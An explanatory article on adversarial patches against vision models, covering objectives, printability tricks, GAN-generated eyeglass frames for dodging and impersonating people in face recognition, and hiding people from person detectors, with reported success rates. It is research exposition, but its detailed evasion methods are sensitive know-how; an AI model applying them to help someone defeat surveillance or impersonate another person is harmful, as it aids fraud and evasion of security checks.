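# Natural-looking and camouflage adversarial patches against object detectors, from printed eyeglass frames to generative models

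## What is an adversarial patch, and how does it make an object detector fail?

An adversarial patch is a bounded, visible pattern, usually on paper, card or cloth, that causes a computer-vision model to make mistakes while the pattern is in view. In an early demonstration, *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. An image classifier (a model that gives a whole picture one label) returned "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a small printed sticker on the table, the same classifier returned "toaster" with 99% confidence.

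Earlier attacks mostly changed the pixels of a digital photograph by amounts too small for a person to see, so the attacker had to edit the image before it reached the model. With a patch, the attacker only needs access to the scene. But people nearby can see the patch too, so a good deal of later work has tried to make patches that look like ordinary things. Much of that work concerns object detectors, which find people, cars and other things in camera images, and it reuses most of the methods behind the earlier, more conspicuous patches.

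### What a detector outputs

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. YOLOv2, the target of several early attacks, reduces an image to a grid 32 times coarser than the original and makes five predictions in every cell (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019, *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*). Each prediction contains the position, width and height of a box, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object), and one score for each class, such as person or dog. An image 416 pixels square therefore yields a 13 × 13 grid and 845 candidate boxes. YOLOv2 does this in a single pass, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first pick out regions with high objectness and then classify their contents with a second network.

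Many of the candidate boxes overlap the same person. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and discards the boxes that overlap it. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) explains that this step makes detectors harder to fool than classifiers, because if a patch suppresses the highest-scoring box, the next highest takes its place. To hide a person from the detector, the patch has to suppress every box that overlaps them, often hundreds or thousands, at different positions and in different shapes.

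An attacker can lower the objectness score, which removes the box and hides the person, or the class score for "person", which tends to keep the box but change its label. Thys and colleagues tried lowering each score alone and the product of the two. In one run that lowered the product, the patch came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. Such a patch works less well against detectors that have no teddy-bear class. Lowering objectness alone was also the most effective method. YOLOv2 still found 26% of the people it had found before, compared with 39% when the patch lowered the product and 78% when it lowered only the class score.

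### How the optimisation works

The attacker freezes the detector's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and lets only the patch's pixels change. The patch usually starts as random colours. The attacker runs the detector over a collection of photographs to locate the people, then pastes the current patch onto each of them, after a random change of size, angle, brightness and contrast. The detector then processes the altered photographs, and the attacker reads off the highest score that it still gives to a person. Backpropagation, the method that also trains neural networks, supplies the gradient: how much a small change in each pixel of the patch would raise or lower that score. The optimiser moves all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers it, and the loop starts again with other photographs and other random changes. In symbols, the attacker looks for the patch $P$ that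 solves

$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_j \, s_j\big(A(x,\,t(P))\big)\Big] + \beta \, TV(P)$$

where $x$ is a training photograph, $t$ a random transformation, $A$ the operation that pastes the patch into the photograph, and $s_j$ the score of candidate box $j$. The last term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the optimiser prefers smooth colours to speckle; $\beta$ sets its weight.

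Published versions differ mainly in the score. Thys and colleagues got their best patch from objectness, while Hu, Kung and colleagues, in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, multiply objectness by the class score and accept either a missed or a mislabelled person. Wu and colleagues replace the maximum with a sum over all boxes. A positive score means "person", and each box contributes $\max(s_j + 1, 0)^2$, so boxes scoring $-1$ or lower contribute nothing. Thys and colleagues also add a penalty for colours that a common printer cannot reproduce. This penalty and total variation are meant to make the optimised pattern usable in print, not to make it look ordinary.

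The random transformation $t$ lets the pattern keep working outside the computer. Earlier adversarial images often stopped working when the camera moved slightly or the light changed. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) therefore optimise the average result over a distribution of views, drawing fresh samples at every gradient step. They call this technique expectation over transformation, and used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier would label it a rifle. Out of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 as "rifle", 16 as another wrong class, and 2 as "turtle". They also found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object's surface. A patch on a walking person has to work across a very wide range of views, which makes it harder to keep discreet.

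### Measuring the damage

An invented example shows how the usual measures work. A set of photographs contains five people and a lamppost that the detector mistakes for a person.

| Box on | Score without patch | Score with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Person B | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Person C | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Person D | 0.80 | no box |
| Person E | 0.50 | no box |
| Lamppost | 0.60 | 0.60 |

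Suppose the operator ignores every box that scores below 0.4. Recall is the share of real people who get a box, which falls from five out of five without the patch to two out of five with it. Precision is the share of boxes that contain a real person, which falls from five in six to two in three. Both numbers depend on the threshold. Average precision (AP) removes that dependence, and a stronger attack produces a lower AP. In its simplest form, one ranks all the boxes by score, notes the precision each time the list reaches another real person, adds up those values and divides by the number of people. Without the patch the values are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5/6, which gives an AP of about 97%. With the patch they are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the two people without a box at any score add nothing, so AP drops to about 48%.

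Papers define attack success rate differently, so a 57% in one and a 50% in another aren't directly comparable. *PADetBench*, a benchmark of physical attacks by Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), defines it as one minus the ratio of a metric under attack to the same metric without the attack. For the example above, that gives 60% if the metric is recall and 50% if it is AP. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), counts video frames in which the detector misses the wearer but still finds the person in ordinary clothes. Wu and colleagues require that no box remains, and record a box over less than half of the person as a partial success. AP results are also hard to compare because their baselines differ. Thys and colleagues, and later Hu and colleagues, treat the detector's own output on unpatched photographs as the correct answer,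 so their starting AP is 100% by construction. Wu and colleagues' starting AP for YOLOv2 is 63.6%.

All of these numbers also include the effect of covering part of a person, which makes them harder to detect whatever the cover looks like. Testing a plain grey rectangle of the same size shows how large that effect is. In Wu and colleagues' tests of YOLOv2, AP was 63.6% with no patch, 48% with a grey one and 10.7% with the optimised one, so covering alone accounts for a bit under a third of the fall. For one version of Faster R-CNN, the figures were 82.2%, 50% and 23.5%, so it accounts for more than half. Hu and colleagues report that grey patches reduce AP from 100% to between 62% and 74%, depending on the detector, so a patch that leaves AP at 65% on their test does little more than a grey one.

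Other controls rule out other explanations. Thys and colleagues tried a patch of random noise, which left recall at 87%. Brown and colleagues found that a pasted-in photograph of a real toaster did far worse than their sticker. When Wu and colleagues held their best patch upside down, it performed poorly, even though its colours, shapes and area were the same. This suggests that the pattern exploits something specific the detector has learned, and that a busy texture alone would not be enough.

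### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's internals and can compute gradients through them, as the procedure above requires. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. A common workaround is to optimise the patch on a model the attacker does have and hope that it transfers, which means that it also works on a model that was not used to make it. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) classify transfer as "grey-box" in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a survey of 94 attacks, whereas Brown and colleagues call it black-box when they optimise a sticker on four classifiers and test it on a fifth.

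Results on how well patches transfer between detectors are mixed. Wu and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch, pasted digitally into photographs, cut AP to 18.1% on the newer YOLOv3 and to 21.5% on a Faster R-CNN model, far lower than grey patches did. A patch optimised against that same Faster R-CNN model was less effective on YOLOv3, leaving AP at 40.2%. Thys and colleagues found that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, and Xu and colleagues' shirts succeeded in only 10% to 13% of frames against a detector they weren't optimised for, even in digital simulation. Part of the gap probably comes from the measures, since AP can fall when a patch merely lowers a detection's confidence score, while a success rate at a fixed threshold changes only if the score drops below that threshold. The usual remedy is to optimise a patch against several detectors at once, which tends to make it somewhat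 weaker against each.

### The conspicuous patches of 2017 to 2020

Brown and colleagues designed their sticker to fool classifiers. They predicted that a detector would label the sticker as a toaster and still detect the other objects in the image. Thys and colleagues instead designed a patch to lower the detector's score for the person behind it. The person held the patch, a cardboard square about 40 cm across, in front of their body. It worked on camera, but only when held near the position used during optimisation.

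Researchers next tried printing patches on clothing, which was harder because cloth wrinkles. When Xu and colleagues printed the cardboard patch on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it, YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18% of frames. They then filmed a shirt with a checkerboard print, tracked how its corners moved as the wearer walked, and added those measured distortions to the random transformations. The resulting shirt succeeded in 74% of frames in simulation and 57% on camera, compared with 37% on camera without the wrinkle model. Its success dropped sharply once the wearer stood at 30 degrees to the camera. YOLOv2 missed a sitting wearer in 32% of frames, and beyond about 7 metres the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly.

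Working at the same time, Wu and colleagues photographed printed clothing in ten places and posters in 15. Their best sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but worked poorly against other detectors. Simulating wrinkles made the patch less effective, contrary to what Xu and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that Xu and colleagues measured real distortions from video, while Wu and colleagues generated theirs at random, which made the optimisation harder.

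These attacks were less successful in a later test. Lian and colleagues rebuilt 23 physical attacks, including the cardboard patch, the T-shirt and the cloak, in a driving simulator and ran them against 48 detectors. Most attacks on person detection had success rates below 20%. The test was simulated, and the attackers had not optimised against most of these detectors, so the results are better evidence of how well the attacks transfer between detectors than of what a white-box attacker could do today.

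None of the three groups that attacked person detectors optimised their patches to look ordinary, and the results did not. Wu and colleagues' strongest patch resembled a crowded painting, with shapes like people and umbrellas, and Hu and colleagues describe patches of this kind as garish and likely to get the attacker caught. Earlier attacks had already used disguises. Printed eyeglass frames fooled face recognition in 2016, and Brown and colleagues made versions of their sticker that passed for tie-dye and kept much of their effectiveness. They also questioned how much disguise matters, since many systems run with no person checking the images, and people who notice a strange sticker may take it for art.

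### GANs and latent space

Several of the later attempts at a disguise rely on a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. The word "adversarial" has a different sense here and has nothing to do with attacks. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and the discriminator $D$ receives either a real photograph or one of the generator's images and estimates the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two to counterfeiters and police. Formally, they play the game

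$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

in which $D$ gains by telling real from generated images and $G$ gains by making that impossible. In the ideal end state the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, and $D$ can do no better than answer one half every time. After training, one can throw the discriminator away and keep the generator as a machine for making pictures.

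The list of numbers $z$ is the latent vector, and all possible latent vectors together form the latent space. Nearby vectors generally give similar images, so moving gradually through the space changes the picture gradually. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line between two vectors, one handwritten digit turned smoothly into another. A latent vector also has far fewer numbers than a patch has pixel values. The patch that Wu and colleagues optimised has 250 × 150 pixels in three colours, or 112,500 free numbers, and nearly all settings of those numbers look like noise. One of the generators that Hu and colleagues use takes a latent vector of 120 numbers and a class such as "dog", and for that class most vectors like those used in training give a recognisable picture of a dog.

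## Why did the eyeglass-frame attacks aim to look ordinary, and how did they do it?

In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned eyeglass frames that made face-recognition networks mistake the wearer for someone else. These networks are classifiers that take a picture of a face and return a probability for each person they have learned to recognise. Sharif and colleagues call the attack dodging if the wearer wants to pass as anyone but herself, and impersonation if she wants to pass as a particular person. The frames were also meant to look like ordinary glasses to an onlooker, a goal that most of the later stickers and cardboard squares of 2017 to 2019 did not share.

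### Inconspicuous and imperceptible

Sharif and colleagues call an attack inconspicuous if neither a person at the scene nor a person watching the camera feed would notice that an attack is taking place. The attacker's changes may be invisible, or, like the eyeglass frames, they may be visible but "seem natural and not representative of an attack".

Imperceptibility is a narrower goal and an easier one to measure, because it compares an altered image with the original. The attacks that Sharif and colleagues built on look for a change $r$ to a photograph $x$ that brings the network's output $f(x+r)$ close to the answer the attacker wants, $h_t$, while keeping the change small:

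$$\min_r \; |f(x+r) - h_t| + \lambda\,|r|$$

A computer can calculate the size of a perturbation, $|r|$, from the pixels alone, but inconspicuousness depends on what onlookers expect, and there is no original to compare against. Swapping black frames for tortoiseshell ones changes thousands of pixels by large amounts without attracting attention, while a single green dot on the tip of the nose changes very few pixels and is easily noticed.

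Sharif and colleagues give two reasons for making an attack inconspicuous. First, it survives at least a cursory look. Heavy makeup might defeat a bank's surveillance system, but it also draws bystanders' attention, and the police can then step in. Second, it gives the wearer plausible deniability. A shopper who objects to face recognition in stores, and whose glasses defeat it, can claim that the system made a mistake. Earlier ways of evading face recognition lacked one or both of these advantages. An artist had designed makeup and hairstyles that hid faces from detection software, and another group had built glasses with infrared lights that flooded the camera with noise, but neither would pass for everyday wear.

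Both reasons hold only if a person is looking, an assumption Brown and colleagues later questioned. In later work, Sharif and colleagues also accepted that someone unlocking a phone by face recognition may not need a disguise, while someone passing an airport camera monitored by a human operator probably does.

### Why tiny changes fail in print

Changes too small to see work very well when the attacker can edit the digital image. Sharif and colleagues used an optimiser that could alter every pixel of a face, and every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded against a network that recognised 2,622 celebrities. The average change per pixel was 1.7, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which people would probably not have noticed.

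They then measured how printing and scanning alter such a pattern. The average error per pixel was 22.9, about 13 times the original change of 1.7, and it varied widely from pixel to pixel. An error that large would obscure any information in the change. A more basic obstacle is that nobody can repaint a living face pixel by pixel.

Sharif and colleagues confined the changes to a small area but allowed large changes within it. Eyeglass frames suit this approach because people wear them on the face, which is what the system examines, and the fronts come in many colours. The thick-rimmed style they chose, known in the trade as "geek" frames, covers about 6.5% of a face image 224 pixels square, or some 3,300 pixels. In digital tests, this restriction had little effect on success. Dodging still succeeded every time, and impersonation succeeded in 92% of attempts against the celebrity network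 and in all attempts against two smaller ones.

### The 2016 objective, term by term

For a wearer who wants to pass as person $t$, the optimiser looks for the frame pattern $r$ that solves

$$\min_r \; \sum_{x \in X} \mathrm{loss}(x + r,\, t) \;+\; \kappa_1\, TV(r) \;+\; \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

where $X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer, $TV$ is total variation, $NPS$ is the non-printability score, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set the weight of each.

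The loss is essentially the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to person $t$. It is about 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and about 0.1 at 0.9, so minimising the loss raises the probability. A wearer who only wants to avoid being recognised sets $t$ to her own identity and reverses the sign, so that the optimiser raises the loss for the correct answer. The loss is summed over a set of images $X$ because photographs of the same face vary. A pattern optimised on 30 to 50 images with slightly different poses is more likely to work on a new image than one optimised on a single image, which may exploit details peculiar to that image. At each step the optimiser also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, since glasses slip. This resembles a limited version of expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues described a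 year later.

Total variation, the smoothness term that later patches also use, has this formula:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

Each pixel contributes one number, which combines its difference from the pixel below and its difference from the pixel to the right. Take two small grids that contain the same nine brightness values:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 & 6 \\ 4 & 7 & 10 \\ 8 & 11 & 14 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 14 & 3 \\ 11 & 4 & 10 \\ 6 & 8 & 7 \end{pmatrix}$$

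In $A$, the brightness rises by 4 with every step down and by 3 with every step to the right. The top-left pixel therefore contributes $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$ to the total variation, as do the three other pixels that have neighbours both below and to the right. If a missing neighbour counts as no difference, the two upper pixels in the last column add 4 each, the first two in the bottom row add 3 each, and the corner adds nothing, for a total of 34. In $B$, the top-left pixel contributes $\sqrt{11^2 + 14^2} \approx 17.8$, and the total is about 61. Minimising total variation therefore favours $A$ over $B$, and a plain colour over both, since its total variation is zero.

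Sharif and colleagues used this term for two reasons. Cameras don't accurately capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels, so a speckled pattern may not survive being photographed. Natural images also tend to consist of smooth areas, so a smooth pattern should be easier to explain away.

The non-printability score penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. For a pixel of colour $\hat p$, and a set $P$ of colours that the printer can produce, it is

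$$NPS(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|$$

and the score of the whole pattern is the sum over its pixels. Because the distances are multiplied together, one small factor is enough to make the result small, so a pixel only has to be close to some printable colour. Suppose that a printer manages three shades of grey, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A pixel of 0.5 scores zero. A pixel of 0.55 scores 0.35 × 0.05 × 0.25, or about 0.004, while a pure white pixel scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08, nearly 20 times as much. Sharif and colleagues reduced more than 10,000 printable colours to 30 representative ones to keep the calculation manageable.

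The disguise comes mostly from the choice of eyeglass frames as the object. The objective only favours smooth colour and has no term for resembling eyeglasses, so a smear of purple, yellow and green can have a low total variation and still look unlike any frames on sale.

### Three wearers in a windowless room

The paper's first three authors wore the printed frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room with no exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. They attacked two networks trained to recognise them, one among ten people and the other among 143. Without the frames, both networks identified all three correctly in every photograph. The table gives the share of photographs in which each attack succeeded. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's probability for the target also passes a threshold that an operator might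 set to limit false matches, 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger.

| Wearer | People the network knows | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author (larger frames) | 10 | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| Second author | 10 | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| Third author | 10 | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| First author | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second author | 143 | 100% | 16% | 0% |
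| Third author | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked reliably, but impersonation depended heavily on the wearer and the target. The third author, a white man of 41, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of photographs, while the second author, a South Asian woman of 24, passed as the former US secretary of state Colin Powell in only 16%. Sharif and colleagues chose the targets at random but tested only six pairs of wearer and target, which is enough to show that impersonation is possible but not to estimate how often it would work.

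The first author gave up some disguise for strength when he attacked the smaller network, an early example of this trade-off. With frames of the normal size, which cover about 6% of the image, he never dodged the network. He was the only one of its ten people who wore glasses in the training photographs, so the network had probably learned to associate glasses with him. He succeeded only with frames that covered 10% of the image, which Sharif and colleagues acknowledge were more conspicuous.

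They also tried a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial face-recognition service that returned only its three most likely names and a confidence score for each. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after 25 to 134 queries on average, but only with digitally added glasses. For dodging, randomly coloured glasses fooled the service immediately on several images, so covering part of the face may in itself explain some of the effect, as with the grey patches on people.

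### Hiding a face from a detector

Face recognition software usually finds the faces in a picture first and then identifies each one. Defeating the first stage gives the wearer more privacy and is also more discreet. At an airport checkpoint, a face matched to the wrong person might raise an alarm, while an undetected face might not. Sharif and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on the Viola-Jones detector, then the most widely used program for finding faces.

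Viola-Jones slides a window over the image and applies a series of increasingly complex tests at each position. A window counts as a face only if it passes all of them, so the attacker needs to make it fail just one. Each test depends on yes-or-no thresholds, which give the optimiser no gradient. Sharif and colleagues approximated these thresholds with smooth curves and then optimised as before.

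In a test on 20 photographs of celebrities, altering the pixels of the face hid 19 of the faces from the detector, but the average change was 16.06 per pixel, summed over the three colour channels, and was sometimes obvious. The researchers then added accessories to the photographs before optimising, choosing them for their colour and contrast: glasses, a blond wig, bright contact lenses, black paint under the eyes and a winter hat. All 20 faces escaped detection, and the average further change fell to 3.01. The accessories thus made much of the change needed to avoid detection, in a visible form that people might accept. These tests were all digital, though, and a change of 3.01 would probably also be lost in the printing error.

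In their 2016 paper, Sharif and colleagues didn't test whether anyone found the frames inconspicuous. They acknowledge that inconspicuousness is subjective and that only a study with human participants could measure it adequately.

### Letting a network learn what frames look like

Before running such a study, the group looked for a better way to make ordinary-looking frames. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) describe several attempts that didn't work. They gradually adjusted the colours of plain frames while holding one or more colour channels fixed. They also tried an evolutionary algorithm that produced symmetric or repeating patterns. Some of these attempts failed to fool the network at all. The rules may also be unnecessary for looking ordinary, since real frames are not always symmetric, and may not be enough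 either.

They concluded that they could not define inconspicuousness with a formula but could give examples of it. A GAN suits this task because it learns to produce images like those in a collection. They called their method adversarial generative nets (AGNs) and first posted it on December 31, 2017, under the title *Adversarial Generative Nets*.

Sharif and colleagues collected the examples through an image search. About 430 queries for glasses in various colours, styles and brands returned 26,520 pictures, including some of cups, vases and company logos. A small classifier selected the 8,340 that showed unworn glasses on a white background. Because the frames differed in shape and angle, the researchers copied the texture of each pair onto one fixed outline. They did this twice per picture, with slightly different results, which gave 16,680 training images. They also adjusted all the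 colours to the range their printer could produce, which served the same purpose as the non-printability score.

An AGN adds a third network to the generator $G$ and discriminator $D$ of a GAN: the face recogniser $F$, which is the target of the attack and whose weights stay fixed. The latent vector has 25 numbers. Sharif and colleagues first trained the generator and discriminator as an ordinary GAN, until the generator made believable frames. They then continued the training with a second goal for the generator, which the article gives as

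$$\min_G \; \sum_z \log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big) \;-\; \kappa \sum_z L_F\big(x + G(z)\big)$$

where $x + G(z)$ is a photograph of the wearer with the generated frames on. The first sum falls as the discriminator takes more of the generated frames for real ones. $L_F$ rises as the attack succeeds. For dodging, it is the total probability that $F$ gives to everyone else minus the probability $p$ that it gives to the wearer. Since the probabilities add up to one, this equals $1 - 2p$. A confident correct recognition, with $p = 0.95$, gives −0.9, and a successful dodge with $p = 0.01$ gives 0.98. For impersonation the formula is the other way round, $2q - 1$, where $q$ is the probability of the target.

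The weight $\kappa$ sets the balance between looking real and fooling the recogniser, but the article uses it in two conflicting ways. In the equation above, a larger $\kappa$ gives more weight to the attack. In the algorithm that Sharif and colleagues print alongside it, the generator follows the combined direction

$$d = \kappa\, d_{\text{real}} + (1 - \kappa)\, d_{\text{fool}}$$

so a larger $\kappa$ gives more weight to realism. Their explanation in words agrees with the algorithm. They settled on $\kappa = 0.25$, which by the algorithm means one part realism to three parts attack. Someone who put the same number into the equation would get the opposite emphasis. The algorithm also scales the two directions to the same length before combining them, so that neither dominates merely because its numbers are larger.

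This second round of training stops as soon as the frames fool the recogniser, or after one pass through the training images at most, because longer runs produced frames that no longer looked ordinary. The training changes the generator itself, gradually moving it away from what it had learned about glasses. Later GAN attacks on object detectors mostly keep the generator fixed and search its latent space.

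With this method, the attacker no longer needs an original image to alter. Sharif and colleagues illustrate this by generating 600,000 handwritten digits, about 8% of which a digit classifier misread. Of the misread digits, they kept the tenth most likely to be legible to people, which left 5,004. None is a slightly altered copy of an existing digit, so the size of the change, $|r|$, has no meaning here.

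### Stronger in print, with two reservations

The three researchers put on glasses again, this time to attack four networks. Two were built on a large face-recognition model called VGG and two on a much smaller one called OpenFace. At first, generated frames with no attack in them dodged the larger VGG network 27% of the time, so the group retrained all four networks on faces with added glasses. After that, such frames dodged the two VGG networks at most 5% of the time, but still dodged one of the OpenFace networks 22% of the time. For each attack, the researchers sampled 48 frames from the generator, printed the one that worked best digitally, and filmed the wearer moving their head up and down, from side to side and in a circle.

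Dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames on average, compared with 67% for the 2016 method on the same task. Impersonation succeeded in about 70%, compared with 31%. Both differences are statistically significant, but both need qualification.

Most of the gap in dodging comes from one wearer, the first author, who had needed the larger frames in 2016 and averaged 9% with the old method and 95% with the new one. The other two wearers averaged 95% with the old method and 99% with the new one.

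The impersonation figures depend on how the researchers chose the targets. When an attempt failed, usually because the generator had produced extreme colours that the printer couldn't reproduce, they drew another target at random. They did this at least once in eight of the 12 cases. The 70% is therefore an average over targets that had already proved feasible for the new method, and the researchers appear to have tested the old method on the same targets. An attacker who has to pass as one specific person should expect a lower success rate. Even among the selected targets, the success rate ranged from 3% to 100% of video frames.

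The frames also worked under different lighting. Dodging still succeeded 96% of the time on average when the room's brightness ranged from that of a dim corridor to that of a well-lit shop, as long as the researchers had modelled the effect of light on the printed colours during training. Turning the head had a larger effect, with a 10-degree turn roughly halving the odds of success against the VGG networks. Eyeglasses that dodged a VGG network on camera also dodged the corresponding OpenFace network in 44% to 52% of video frames, compared with 20% to 28% in the other direction.

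### What 301 people thought of the frames

The 2019 article also contains the human study that the 2016 paper had put off. Sharif and colleagues used an online service to recruit 301 people in the United States, aged 18 to 73, with a median age of 29. About half were women. The researchers said they were developing an algorithm for designing eyeglass patterns, and asked participants to label each pair of frames as real or algorithmically generated. Each participant saw 15 real designs and 15 attack designs in random order. All the designs had the same outline and differed only in colouring, because the real ones came from the training images.

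| Frames | Share of answers that were "real" |
|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
| AGN, all attacks together | 47% |
| AGN, digital attacks | 49% |
| AGN, attacks for printing | 45% |
| 2016 method, digital | 31% |
| 2016 method, digital, with a limit on colour changes | 30% |
| 2016 method, for printing | 34% |

Participants judged even the real designs to be computer-generated 39% of the time, probably because they were looking at flat pictures rather than photographs of glasses. Sharif and colleagues therefore didn't expect people to call attack frames real 100% of the time. They counted attack frames as inconspicuous if people called them real about as often as they did real ones. The AGN frames fell short of that criterion, at 47% against 61%, a statistically significant difference. They did much better than the frames from the 2016 method, which people mostly recognised as artificial.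 The lack of a smoothness term doesn't fully explain the 2016 method's poor result. The digital version omitted the term, but the version for printing included it, and people still called those frames real only 34% of the time.

Limiting the colour changes did not make the frames look more ordinary, which supports the distinction between inconspicuous and imperceptible. The optimiser started from plain frames and could move each colour value by at most 47% of its range, the tightest limit that left the attack about as successful as before. These frames scored 30% for looking ordinary, compared with 31% for frames without the limit. A limit of 12% weakened the attack badly, with dodging succeeding in 37% to 85% of attempts, depending on the network, and impersonation in at most 13%.

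The frames also varied widely in how real they looked. Participants called the most convincing 26% of the digital AGN frames real more than 60% of the time, as often as they did the most convincing half of the real designs. Among frames for printing, 14% reached that level. A patient attacker could pick from these. In the physical tests, however, the researchers chose each pair for its attack strength, so the frames they wore were not necessarily the most convincing ones.

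It is less certain how well these ratings apply to the 2016 definition, which concerns people who see someone in glasses, in person or on a screen, and have no particular reason to be suspicious. The participants saw isolated, flat patterns, knew that some came from an algorithm, and were asked to find them, which probably made them more critical than a passer-by would be. But nobody saw the frames on a face, where paper stuck to the front of the glasses might give the wearer away. A person can also think that a computer designed a pattern without suspecting an attack, since many real products have strange patterns.

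### The price of asking for more

Sharif and colleagues' frames looked less real when the same designs had to work for many people. In one experiment, the researchers wanted a few pairs of glasses that would let almost anyone dodge recognition, including people whose photographs were not used in training. When a single generator had to serve a large number of people, it began to produce conspicuous patterns that no longer resembled glasses. The researchers then sorted the people into groups of about ten with similar faces and trained a separate generator for each group, which they judged to improve the results. With 100 people in the training set and ten pairs of frames to choose from, 92% of the remaining people could dodge the larger VGG network and 94% the larger OpenFace network in digital tests. But in the same ratings, participants called these shared frames real only 38% of the time,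 compared with 52% for digital frames that served a single dodger. A patch meant to hide any person from an object detector must also work on people whose images were not used to optimise it.

The other experiment added a defence, a network that examines the recogniser's internal activity and classifies each image as an attack or not. It made no mistakes on test images of people it had not trained on. The researchers then trained the generator to fool both this attack detector and the face recogniser. Dodging still succeeded in every attempt, and impersonation in 90% to 100%, about the same as without the defence. The share of "real" answers for these frames fell from 49% to 43%, so the extra requirement made the disguise slightly less convincing.

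## How can a patch be held to a chosen picture or style?

Sharif and colleagues trained a network on thousands of examples of ordinary glasses because they could not write a formula for what such glasses look like. Other researchers chose a single reference picture, such as a painting or a photograph of a dog, and kept the patch close to it. The optimiser still changes the patch's pixels directly, as it does for a conspicuous patch, but the method either penalises differences from the reference or limits how much each pixel can change.

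### How the weight on the picture works

With a penalty, the attacker solves

$$\min_P \; L_{det}(P) + \beta\, D(P, N)$$

where $L_{det}$ is the score that the detector still gives to the person, $N$ is the reference picture, $D$ measures how much the patch differs from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

An invented patch with only two pixels shows what $\beta$ does. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and both pixels are 0.2 in the reference. Suppose the detector's score is $4(1-a)^2 + (1-b)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two brightness values. The attack is then strongest when both pixels are white, and the first pixel matters four times as much as the second. If the penalty is $\beta[(a-0.2)^2 + (b-0.2)^2]$, the best values are

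$$a = \frac{4 + 0.2\beta}{4 + \beta} \qquad b = \frac{1 + 0.2\beta}{1 + \beta}$$

| Weight β | First pixel | Second pixel | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strongest attack) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 2.21 |
| Reference picture | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.20 |

At a weight of 1, the attack keeps over 90% of its effect, but the second pixel has moved halfway back to the reference. At a weight of 16, the patch looks much like the reference but keeps less than a third of the effect. The first pixel always stays further from the reference than the second, because changing it lowers the score more. A hard limit of 0.2 per pixel would instead move both pixels the same distance, to 0.4, for a score of 1.8.

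A real detector's score doesn't have such a simple shape, so researchers find a suitable weight by trial and error. Weights from different papers aren't comparable because each paper measures the attack and the resemblance on its own scale.

### AdvCam: copying a texture

Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, used style transfer, which redraws one picture in the colours and textures of another. Their method, AdvCam, attacks image classifiers, and they left testing on object detectors to future work.

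The attacker chooses a photograph of an object, a region of it to alter, and a style image. To disguise an attack on a stop sign, for example, the style image might show stains or snow. The optimiser then minimises

$$L = L_s + L_c + L_m + \lambda L_{adv}$$

where $L_s$ is the style loss, $L_c$ the content loss, $L_m$ a smoothness loss similar to total variation, and $L_{adv}$ the adversarial loss. The weight $\lambda$ multiplies the attack, so here a larger weight means a stronger attack and less disguise.

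The style and content losses both use a pretrained network that turns an image into feature maps. Each map records how strongly one feature, such as a colour or a stripe, appears at each position. A Gram matrix is a table with one entry for each pair of maps, calculated by multiplying the two maps position by position and adding up the products. It shows which features tend to occur together but not where they occur. The style loss is the squared difference between the Gram matrices of the altered image and the style image, summed over all the network's convolutional layers.

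Suppose an image has four places, with red at the first two and stripes at the first and last. The red map is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the stripe map is (1, 0, 0, 1). The Gram matrix contains 2 for red with itself, 2 for stripes with themselves, and 1 for red with stripes, because they share one place. If everything moves one place to the right, with the last place wrapping round to the first, the maps become (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The Gram matrix stays the same, so the style loss between the two images is zero.

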